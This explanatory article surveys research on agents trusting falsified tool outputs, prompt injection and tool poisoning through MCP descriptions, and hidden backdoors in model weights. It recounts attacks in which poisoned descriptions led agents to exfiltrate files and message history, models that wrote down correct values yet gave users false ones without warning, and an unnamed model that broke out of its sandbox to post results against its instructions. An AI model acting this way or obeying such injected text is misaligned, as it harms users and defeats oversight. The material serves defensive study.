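Even when a model could answer a search question correctly on its own, a plausible false result led it to give the wrong answer more than half the time. For example, all 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading falsified results.

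Models varied widely around these averages, and being good at arithmetic evidently doesn't ensure that a model will reject a calculator's wrong answer. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer-30B both solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but with the milder errors, GPT-5.4-nano adopted the false result 60.4% of the time and Muse only 4.9%.

Larger models generally had lower adoption rates, though not with every tool. The researchers also ran the plausible search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, with 90 questions, each run once. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. These results are better than the average for the original 14 models, but the test was small. The uncertainty interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Stronger models have also come out since.

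The problem persisted in harder tasks. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, falsifying both tools cut accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%. In another test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, and the override rate reached 91.9%. I would discount that figure somewhat, because some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. The models got only 40% of these questions right without the report, and guessing among four options gets 25%.

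In the search test, the false answer replaced the true one throughout the results, which matters a great deal because the agent had nothing to compare it with. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaced only one or three of the ten results with pages promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the agent recommended it. Across 13 models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded in 0.8% of attempts against GPT-5.4-mini, but the same model adopted 72.0% of Yang and colleagues' plausible false answers.

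The genuine results probably explain much of the gap, although recommending a product is a different task from stating a fact. Chen and colleagues also found that attacks worked more often when more distinct sources agreed, while repeating the same source made no difference. Models therefore seem to compare the sources they are given, but this doesn't help much when a single tool server supplies all the evidence.

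### Doubts that never reach the user

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for signs that a model noticed something wrong. Yang and colleagues did this for runs in which the model went on to adopt the false content. In such runs with a code executor, two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is available, mentioned some conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, a broad category that includes remarks about rounding and formatting. In 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, the two models wrote down the correct value and then gave the user the false one.

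Reasoning from the two GPT models mentioned a conflict far less often, in at most 14.6% of the runs. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out these mentions.

Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers containing false content came with a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from Muse. Without Muse, the figure was 1.5%.

The researchers also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In each of three models, a simple classifier could use these numbers to separate true code outputs from false ones almost perfectly. The classifier may have relied partly on easy cues, such as a reversed sign. Still, the models seem to hold information about the error that they don't use in their answers.

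### When a tool is worse than no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a bad tool does worse than one that gets no evidence. They kept the agent program, prompt and step limit the same and changed only what each search returned. The questions required facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

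The model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with clean retrieval and 22.3 with no evidence. It scored 4.7 with paragraphs from the wrong pages and 9.5 with closely related but wrong pages, both worse than having no evidence.

Excessive trust may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the evidence was misleading, which suggests that it often searched without success until it ran out of steps. But wasted searches can't explain why a small test with a calculator found the same pattern. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of word problems with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when it returned wrong numbers.

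The agent mostly recovered if good evidence arrived later. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, not far below its score when every search was clean.

These numbers give a rough idea of how unreliable a tool can be before an agent would do better without it. Suppose each question gets either wholly clean or wholly misleading returns, and p is the share of questions with misleading ones. The average score with the tool is then

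(1 − p) × 44.8 + p × 4.7

Setting this equal to 22.3, the score with no evidence, gives

p = (44.8 − 22.3) / (44.8 − 4.7) = 22.5 / 40.1 ≈ 0.56

The tool helps on average until about 56% of questions get misleading results, but this break-even point depends on the model. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with clean evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading evidence, so its break-even point is about 21%. It is lower because GPT-4o could already answer many of the questions without the tool, which left less room for clean evidence to raise its score and more for misleading evidence to reduce it. As models learn more, the break-even point may keep falling.

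The calculation is also no reassurance against an attacker who chooses the question, because averaging over questions makes sense if errors fall on them more or less at random. Suppose a tool server returns clean evidence for 999 questions in every 1,000 and misleading evidence for the one the attacker cares about. Qwen2.5-7B's average score would fall by 0.04 points, which no ordinary test would detect. But its expected score on the chosen question would be 4.7, which is lower than it would be with no tool. The server's excellent record makes this worse because it gives everyone a reason to keep using the server.

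An attacker may not need to control the whole tool. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built an invented web of 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still there and the agent could take up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. GPT-5 made 6.61 tool calls on average, barely more than the 6.45 it made without the false article. The accuracy of people using the same search interface fell only from 98% to 93%, though this was a small test meant to show that the questions were answerable.

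Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents recover. The results probably differ because the misleading first page in their study usually didn't answer the question, so the agent had to continue. Shah and Ozgur's false article did answer it, so the agent had little reason to look further. The model also had no knowledge of its own to check the article against, because the whole world was invented.

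### Why models defer, and when they should

One probable cause is that developers train and test models on tools that work. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that evaluations of tool use have largely focused on normal operation, and *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) makes a similar point about the methods for teaching it. Even when researchers include failures, the tool may report them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for instance, a tool that failed during training returned a message saying it was unavailable. This can teach a model how to handle an error message, but not how to handle a normal-looking answer that is wrong.

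*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small chat models on factual questions and found that they handled failed tool calls much better than false answers. The models declined to answer in 73.9% to 99.5% of cases when the tool returned an error. But when it returned a false answer and the model had known the true one, the models kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.

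The other cause is that tools are usually right. When their own answer was wrong and the tool's was correct, the same four models followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases, which is what their users would want. Defenders of deference can say that a model that follows its tools will be right more often than one that overrides them.

Suppose a calculator is right 99.9% of the time, a model working alone is right 93% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the calculator is right and the model is wrong is 0.999 × 0.07, or about 0.07. The probability of the reverse is 0.001 × 0.93, or about 0.0009. When the two disagree, the calculator is therefore about 75 times as likely as the model to be right. On these numbers, the model should nearly always give up its own answer, and a high override rate would be a sign of good judgement.

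This is a good defence of adopting a code result that is off by 5%, but a much weaker defence of adopting one that no functioning calculator would produce. With the larger errors, Yang and colleagues' models still abandoned a correct answer 22.7% of the time, and the four GPT models did so between 41.1% and 54.8% of the time. The defence also doesn't excuse models for failing to mention that the code result disagreed with their own answer.

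The defence also assumes a very reliable tool. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the same calculation favours the model by nearly six to one. Some real tools are about that unreliable. *RSure-Agent* (2026) reports error rates of 22.7% to 41.3% on three benchmarks for analysing satellite and aerial images, and the tools gave no warning of any of the errors. A sensible agent would therefore estimate how reliable each tool is. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), researchers who study how people use automation also call for trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

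Agents may not check whether a tool's output is reliable, even when they can. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a program that predicts the subject of a research paper from its citations. The program also provided a score that flagged predictions likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, an agent with 7 billion weights called the program once, accepted its prediction and never looked at the score. The agent's answers matched the program's at least 97.6% of the time. A model with 1.5 billion weights matched only about 60% of the time, but it was also worse at using the tool, so its disagreement wasn't a sign of scepticism.

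Tools' natural mistakes may do less harm than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. When the agent already had the right answer and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This figure is approximate, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on about a third of the examples, but it suggests that the override rates for planted errors overstate the everyday risk. Those rates are still the relevant ones for a supply-chain attack, where the attacker designs the error to be believed.

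### Does it matter who the information comes from?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can learn in training to favour a source with a good record. Models in use have strong preferences between sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave pairs of articles with the same content but different publishers' names to 12 models. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred some publishers. With real news stories, swapping the publishers' names between articles changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

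Some source preferences are reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. But a preference for a name can also outweigh the evidence. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had agents search for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the agent picked just one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disliked site, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. With the sites reversed, it picked the worse item 2% of the time.

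Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. When one source was paired with the better item more often in the training examples, the model learned to use the source as a shortcut. This works as long as the name is genuine. But a tool return is only text, so whoever writes it can usually include a respected name, and Khan and colleagues warn of this kind of impersonation.

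A disreputable source name, however, does little to make a model doubt a claim that nothing else contradicts. Yang and colleagues labelled their falsified search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to consider the labels. The models' average rate of adopting the false answers stayed between 71.1% and 72.4% for all four labels. Source preferences seem to matter when a model has to choose between competing items, and much less when every result gives the same false answer.

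Models might also trust a result more because it is formatted as a tool return. When Yang and colleagues had the user, rather than the code executor, supply the false arithmetic results, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. For search results and summaries, adoption hardly changed. The models with user-supplied results also had no code executor to call, so format wasn't the only difference. Perhaps models recalculate a number the user gives them but treat a calculation they have handed to a tool as finished.

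Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tried to isolate the effect of the tool-result format. Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code of a made-up item or abstain. It never repeated a false code stated in one of its own earlier messages. When a tool result stated the false code, Opus 5 repeated it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder reran the test four days later. Bronder then tested a tool result and ordinary text that were both introduced in advance as records to inspect. Opus 5 adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Ordinary text can evidently be as persuasive as a tool result if the prompt presents it as something to rely on.

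### Asking the model to check

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three such prompts on six models. The table shows the two that worked best.

| Prompt | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy with true returns | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the return with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
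| Verify conflicting returns with further tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 30.4% |

The comparison prompt reduced adoption more for search and summaries, but it also made the models doubt true returns, which the verification prompt did not do. Neither prompt solved the problem. The verification prompt could not solve it because the agent had to verify with the same falsified tool, which gave the same false answer when queried again.

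Checking works better when the second answer is correct. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) falsified the result of one tool call in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 then got 72.4% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 81.5%. When the agent program forced the models to reconsider before submitting, both got 100%. An optional checking tool helped little or not at all, because the models seldom used it. The problems were easy enough to do in one's head, though, and in 11 of the 55 forced checks the model repeated the call and got the true result. In another of Bronder's experiments, Opus 5 had a reliable checker, used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

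A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research system in daily use at the Pilsudski Institute in New York, where agents misled users with no attacker involved. The tools worked, but their output left out facts such as a cap on the number of results. In one test, models acting as verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, then rejected them every time after Jeffries added the missing facts to the tool's output.

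Reliability labels on tool results might help, but the effect so far is small. When the six models were told to consider the label, they adopted false search results an average of 70.3% of the time under a "Low" label and 74.9% under "High", compared with 75.4% with no label or instruction. Someone also has to know which results deserve the low label, and a malicious server can label its false results "High".

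Further training has not fixed the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three models on searches that included false results. The most consistent method gave each model pairs of answers and rewarded the one that resisted the false content. All three models then adopted false content less often, but the rate fell by at most 4.7 percentage points. Training on examples of successful resistance made two of the three models adopt it more often. Varlamov and colleagues had somewhat better results with their small models, but nearly every improvement brought a new weakness, such as answering more often after a tool error.

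Distrusting tools also has drawbacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted all of Chen and colleagues' manipulated pages, rejected a legitimate agent framework in 8 of 10 tests that contained no manipulation. An agent that rejects a false tool result also has only the information it had before. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that caught nearly all the false evidence, but Qwen2.5-7B's answers improved only modestly because the model often couldn't answer correctly without that evidence.

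## Why do agents follow instructions that come with a tool?

A false version number in a tool return can mislead a coding agent about one fact. An instruction to open a private file and send it somewhere can do more damage, because the agent may well have the access to carry it out. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent reads text in outside material and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The text can be in a tool return, a skill, a project file or a tool description, which the model reads before anyone has used the tool.

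### Commands and data in one sequence

The single sequence of text that the small firm's model receives also includes a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent program) and probably a file of rules for the project. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens in the sequence, and it uses them in the same way whether they belong to the user's request, a tool description or a tool return.

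*When Context Gets Root* (2026) ranks the source labels on messages in the main interfaces between programs and models. System and developer instructions are at the top, user messages are in the middle, and tool results are at the bottom. But only training makes a model respect this ranking, so a sentence in a tool result can still change what the model does.

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that lets customers look up orders by surname has to combine its own command with whatever the customer types. Early sites pasted the two together, so a visitor who typed part of a command instead of a surname could make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats anything the customer types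 as a surname.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks gives developers false hope. A language model has no separate slot for data. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the CV as one sequence of tokens to continue. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, although they can prevent SQL injection.

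The argument shows that a model can't guarantee the separation. Only measurement can show how often a model will get it wrong, because a model could in principle learn the difference so well that it almost never does.

### The confused deputy

David C thinks an older idea, the confused deputy, is a better guide. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose a report generator can write to every folder on a company's server and lets staff choose where to save their reports. An employee with no access to the payroll file can still destroy it by having the program save a report over it. The program should have checked whether the employee had permission to write to that file, but it relied on its own permission instead.

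Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding that check. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one such case and sets out countermeasures. In this case, servers that pass requests on to another company's service can let an attacker obtain access codes without proper consent.

An agent is harder to fix. It has its user's access to files, email and code, and it takes plain-language requests from anyone whose text gets into the context window. To apply the right person's permissions, it would have to know whose request it is carrying out, and it can't reliably tell that from a single sequence of tokens. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

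### Why a tool description is a special case

An agent could summarise a web page while ignoring every instruction on it, but it needs the instructions in a tool description to use the tool. An honest description may include a required date format or a recommendation to use another tool for large files.

This makes bad descriptions difficult to filter out. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried a simple scanner on descriptions from 45 test attacks and on 125 harmless ones. The scanner rejected only 20 of the attacks and flagged nine of the harmless descriptions, six of them because they referred the model to another tool on the same server.

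The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so text from one server can change how the agent uses a tool from another. Some agent programs also put the descriptions in the system prompt, which models learn to trust most.

The security company Invariant Labs made the problem public in April 2025. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes one of the company's demonstrations, in which a tool supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers. The description was part of the model's input, but users normally couldn't see it. Researchers now call this tool poisoning.

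In a second demonstration, the agent was connected to a genuine WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server exploited the agent's authority to send messages, and the agent used the genuine server's tool to send the user's message history to a number the attacker chose. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and replaced that description later. The replacement came after the second use, according to NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency. Practitioners call such a change after approval a rug pull.

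### How often poisoned descriptions work

Three benchmarks give a fairly good picture, although their numbers are hard to compare. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) added poisoned descriptions to the tools of 45 real MCP servers and recorded which calls the models tried to make. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the agent act in a sealed test environment and looked for traces of harm, such as a changed file. Shaikh and Montaruli ran models inside 12 frameworks, the software packages that developers build agents with, and counted an attack as successful if the agent made the harmful call or contacted a server that stood in for the attacker's.

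| Benchmark | Who ran it | Size | Attack success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two Chinese universities | 20 model settings, 1,348 cases | 36.5% on average, from 5.1% (Qwen3-14B without reasoning) to 72.8% (o1-mini) | Under 3% for every model |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 8 models, 32 cases, five runs each | From 72.3% (Qwen3 32B) to 99.7% (GPT-4o) | "A minority of cases", mostly Claude models |
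| Shaikh and Montaruli | Dynatrace, a software vendor | 18 models, 12 frameworks, 45 cases | 22.9% overall, from 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) to 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) | 223 in 530 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 |

Liu and colleagues' attacks would also have been hard for users to notice, because the agents still completed the user's actual request in at least 91% of cases with every model. Adding a filter for malicious text lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but did not lower it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues think the filter let attacks through because the malicious text looked like a normal requirement of the tool.

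The paper also reports that attacks worked more often through a familiar tool with an altered description (95.2%) than through a new tool (82.8%), and suggests that models scrutinise familiar tools less. That would make rug pulls more worrying, but the evidence is weak. The two kinds of attack also differed in wording, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. For DeepSeek V3, the rates for both kinds of attack are well above the model's stated overall rate of 84.8%.

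Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests, 90.0% in Liu and colleagues', and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The gap probably comes from differences between the tests, not from a change in the model. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary task without an attack, so a low success rate in their results could just mean that the model handled tools badly in their set-up.

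The evidence of real resistance is better for Claude Opus 4.8, which often refused and cited the poisoned description as the reason. Attacks succeeded in 1.5% of its runs, compared with 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Shaikh and Montaruli ran these tests in July 2026, and the leading labs have released newer models since.

Only 12.1% of the 2,113 successful attacks ended in confirmed theft, meaning that the planted secret reached the stand-in server. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the server but did not deliver the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made the harmful call, but usually to a dummy tool that could not send anything.

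Agents sometimes refuse an instruction in words but still carry it out. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an older benchmark, where between 5% and 28% of successful attacks also included a refusal.

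Both academic benchmarks suggest that more capable models are easier to exploit because they follow instructions more carefully. In Wang and colleagues' test, turning on Qwen3's reasoning raised the average attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points. Newer results show a less consistent pattern. The attack success rate fell from 14.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, but rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. What a company trains its models to resist seems to matter more than how capable they are.

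The frameworks provided almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all of them and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions. In nine, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Two did better by accident, because Pydantic AI rejects a server that reuses another tool's name and AG2 rarely completes the outgoing call.

### Teaching models to rank instructions

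The main response has been to train models to rank instructions by source, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* in April 2024. They didn't want models to refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because many are harmless, so they trained the model to consider whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranking ones. Under this approach, the model should follow a tool description that asks for dates in a certain format, because that helps with the user's request, but not one that asks for the user's private keys.

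That first version had three ranks and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. OpenAI's current ranking has four: system, developer, user and tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the ranking is difficult to teach. A model may break it only because it misunderstood an instruction, real conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and a model can learn to score well by refusing too much. Training on the paper's new dataset improved GPT-5-Mini's robustness by an average of 10% across 16 benchmarks.

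Other researchers have tried to mark the source of text more firmly in the model's input. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) mentions instructional segment embeddings, which add a signal to each token showing what kind of text it belongs to. An outsider can't forge that signal by writing text. But the model still has to learn how to use it, so its ranking of instructions remains a learned tendency.

The low rates for the latest Claude models suggest that some form of training works. Shaikh and Montaruli consider safety training the most likely explanation, but they tested every model with the same attacks, which they took from published techniques. A model that had seen similar attacks in training might do well on this test but worse on new attacks.

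Ranking instructions can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) retells an OpenAI report about an unnamed model that was told to post the results of a long task only to Slack, a workplace chat service. A public code repository contained a request, normal for its usual readers, that contributors submit their results there. The model followed that request, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that confined it, and submitted its results to the repository.

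### Why a small failure rate still matters

A parameterised query doesn't let one malicious surname in 250 through. Claude Fable 5's success rate of 0.4% means roughly that. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 33% chance in 100. At Opus 4.8's rate of 1.5%, 100 attempts give a 78% chance. At GPT-5.5's rate of 12.4%, six attempts give a better than even chance.

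Repeating a failed attack gains less than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, 93.5% of the results were the same. Attempts are closer to independent if the attacker varies the attack. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, and a determined attacker can learn from failures, which would raise p.

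Failed attempts can expose the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, and a model that refuses and explains why may alert the user. But anyone can pay for access to a commercial model, so an attacker can do much of the trial and error out of the victim's sight.

A large user base also helps an attacker. A malicious server with 10,000 users provides 10,000 chances to attack, spread over different models, tasks and settings. At a success rate of 0.4%, about 40 users would be victims.

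### What users have to approve

If a model obeys the wrong text, a person could still catch the mistake before the agent acts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page on tools in the July 2026 version of the standard, says that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. Technical standards use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. In April 2025, when the standard had the same sentence, Willison suggested that developers treat this "should" as a "must".

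Model Context Protocol's general principles are stricter. Under them, host applications must obtain explicit consent before using any tool, and descriptions of a tool's behaviour should be treated as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the same text, the protocol cannot enforce these principles.

The rules are even looser about changes. A server's list of tools may change, and the server should announce it when it does. Since July, only programs that have opted in receive these announcements (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The page on tools doesn't require a program to ask the user again when a tool's description changes. Announcements would offer little protection against a malicious server, since it could choose not to send them.

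A program could protect its users without the server's help by storing a hash of each tool description when the user approves it and asking for approval again if the hash changes. Like pinning a package, this would catch later changes but not a description that was bad from the start. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares descriptions this way.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven finished products in November 2025, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Five did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline asked users to approve tool calls, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. People who approve dozens of calls a day also tend to stop reading them. The tested versions are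 a year old, and the products may have improved. According to the NSA document of May 2026, many programs ask for consent at first but often let an approved server change what it does without asking again.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of product matters more than the choice of model. This seems to contradict Shaikh and Montaruli, but they tested frameworks with nobody there to approve anything, while Huang and colleagues tested finished products, some with approval screens, mostly running the same model. If a framework passes everything through, the only defences left are the product's approval screen and the model's training.

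The frameworks' developers mostly consider this someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that host applications should defend against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, which its documentation describes as trusted.

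Microsoft's reply has some force because many MCP servers are programs that users install on their own computers, and a malicious program can often steal files without a model's help. The reply is much weaker for a server that runs on someone else's machine. Such a server has no direct access to the user's files or messages, but it can send a description to an agent that has access.

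## Can a trained model be inspected for tampering?

A tool description is in plain language, so anyone can read it, but the small firm's checkpoint is a file of several billion numbers. Before using it, the firm would like to know whether loading the file will run somebody else's code, which could steal passwords, and whether the weights will make the model misbehave. People often confuse these two questions when they call a model "malicious" or "safe". Either problem can occur without the other, so checking that a file contains no code doesn't rule out sabotaged weights.

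### Code inside a model file

Most AI developers work in Python, which can save objects in a standard format called pickle. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a program that loads the file carries them out. Those steps can run other code, so loading a stranger's model may run their code with your access to files and passwords. Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024, researchers reported about a hundred such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

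The safetensors format removes this possibility. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how to arrange them, but no code for the loader to run, so the firm doesn't have to judge whether such code is harmless. Some models come with separate scripts, though, and the program that loads the file can have bugs.

Many models still use older formats, so the sites that host them scan uploads for known malware and for steps that a saved model doesn't need. Microsoft, which scans prominent models in its catalogue, considers malware in models a well-understood risk and recommends ordinary malware tools as the first line of defence. Scanners can miss malware, so a safe format is better protection than a clean scan. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes a platform that scanned malicious model files and failed to detect them.

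### Reading the weights

None of these measures deals with the weights themselves. If someone sabotages a login program to accept a second password, a reviewer can find the line of source code that accepts it. A checkpoint is what Cesarano and Monperrus call a trained component rather than a symbolic one, and no line in the file corresponds to a particular behavior. The same is true of models made from other models, for example by fine-tuning or by merging two checkpoints.

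The firm can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication the model performs. But reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take about 250 years, and the reader still wouldn't know how the model responds to any particular bug report. A weight's effect depends on the input and on the other weights, so the practical way to learn what the model does with an input is to run it.

Researchers can partly interpret a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, so they knew which prompts to compare.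 The features that detected a trigger also didn't necessarily control the change of language, so finding one didn't necessarily give the researchers a way to stop it.

### Why testing isn't enough

The obvious alternative is to run the model and see what it does. Suppose the firm tries 10,000 typical bug reports and every answer is fine. If the model misbehaved on 0.03% of such reports, the probability of this clean result would be

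(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

The firm can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03%. This bound is useful for assessing accidental failures but provides almost no information about a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear in any bug report until the attacker writes one containing it.

The firm can't realistically guess the trigger either. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens. Trying a million of them per second would take about 300 billion years.

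In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that buys a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But a dishonest seller could have built in a backdoor that gets any application approved if a few details are slightly changed, and could sell applicants those changes. Random tests would miss the backdoor because inputs with those exact details are so rare.

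The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors that a range of safety training methods failed to remove. One model gave the same hostile reply whenever the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' poisoned computer-operating agents also survived clean post-training, which suggests that the problem persists.

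The main result of *Sleeper Agents*, now almost three years old, was about removing backdoors, though people sometimes cite it as if it showed that nobody can find them. Later work on detection has been more encouraging, but any detector has limits.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be detected

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some backdoors, no efficient test will work, even one that hasn't been invented yet, provided that certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. A test is efficient if its computing time stays manageable as the model gets bigger.

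The proof concerns a dishonest company that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to get whichever category it wants. The proof has two versions, which give the inspector different amounts of access.

| | Inspector can only send inputs and see outputs | Inspector also sees the weights and training data |
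|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network |
| What is infeasible without the key | Finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Telling whether the model has a backdoor |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm |

The first version applies to every classifier, but its guarantee is weaker because an inspector with access to the weights could still notice something. The second hides the backdoor even from that inspector, but only in networks much simpler than a modern language model. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended this kind of guarantee to a class of neural networks and language models under a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

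These proofs rule out a scanner that can certify any model from any untrusted maker. They don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Attackers may use weaker methods than the ones in the proofs, just as many people protect their files with guessable passwords even though practically unbreakable encryption exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the first kind of backdoor can also survive a little further training, so buyers can't rely on that training to remove a backdoor they can't detect.

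### Backdoors from poisoned data

The attacker in these proofs controls the training process. Somebody who slips a few hundred documents into a public dataset has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable. They pointed to existing statistical methods that can find traces of poisoned examples.

Kaneko (2026) proved a related result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. The attacker would like this rule to work like a digital signature, so that they can produce new triggers at will and nobody else can work out what the triggers have in common.

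Kaneko showed that attackers can't achieve this if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark some inputs for the bad response and others for the normal one. The training program has to learn the rule from those examples. If it succeeds, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the training fails and the attacker has no working backdoor.

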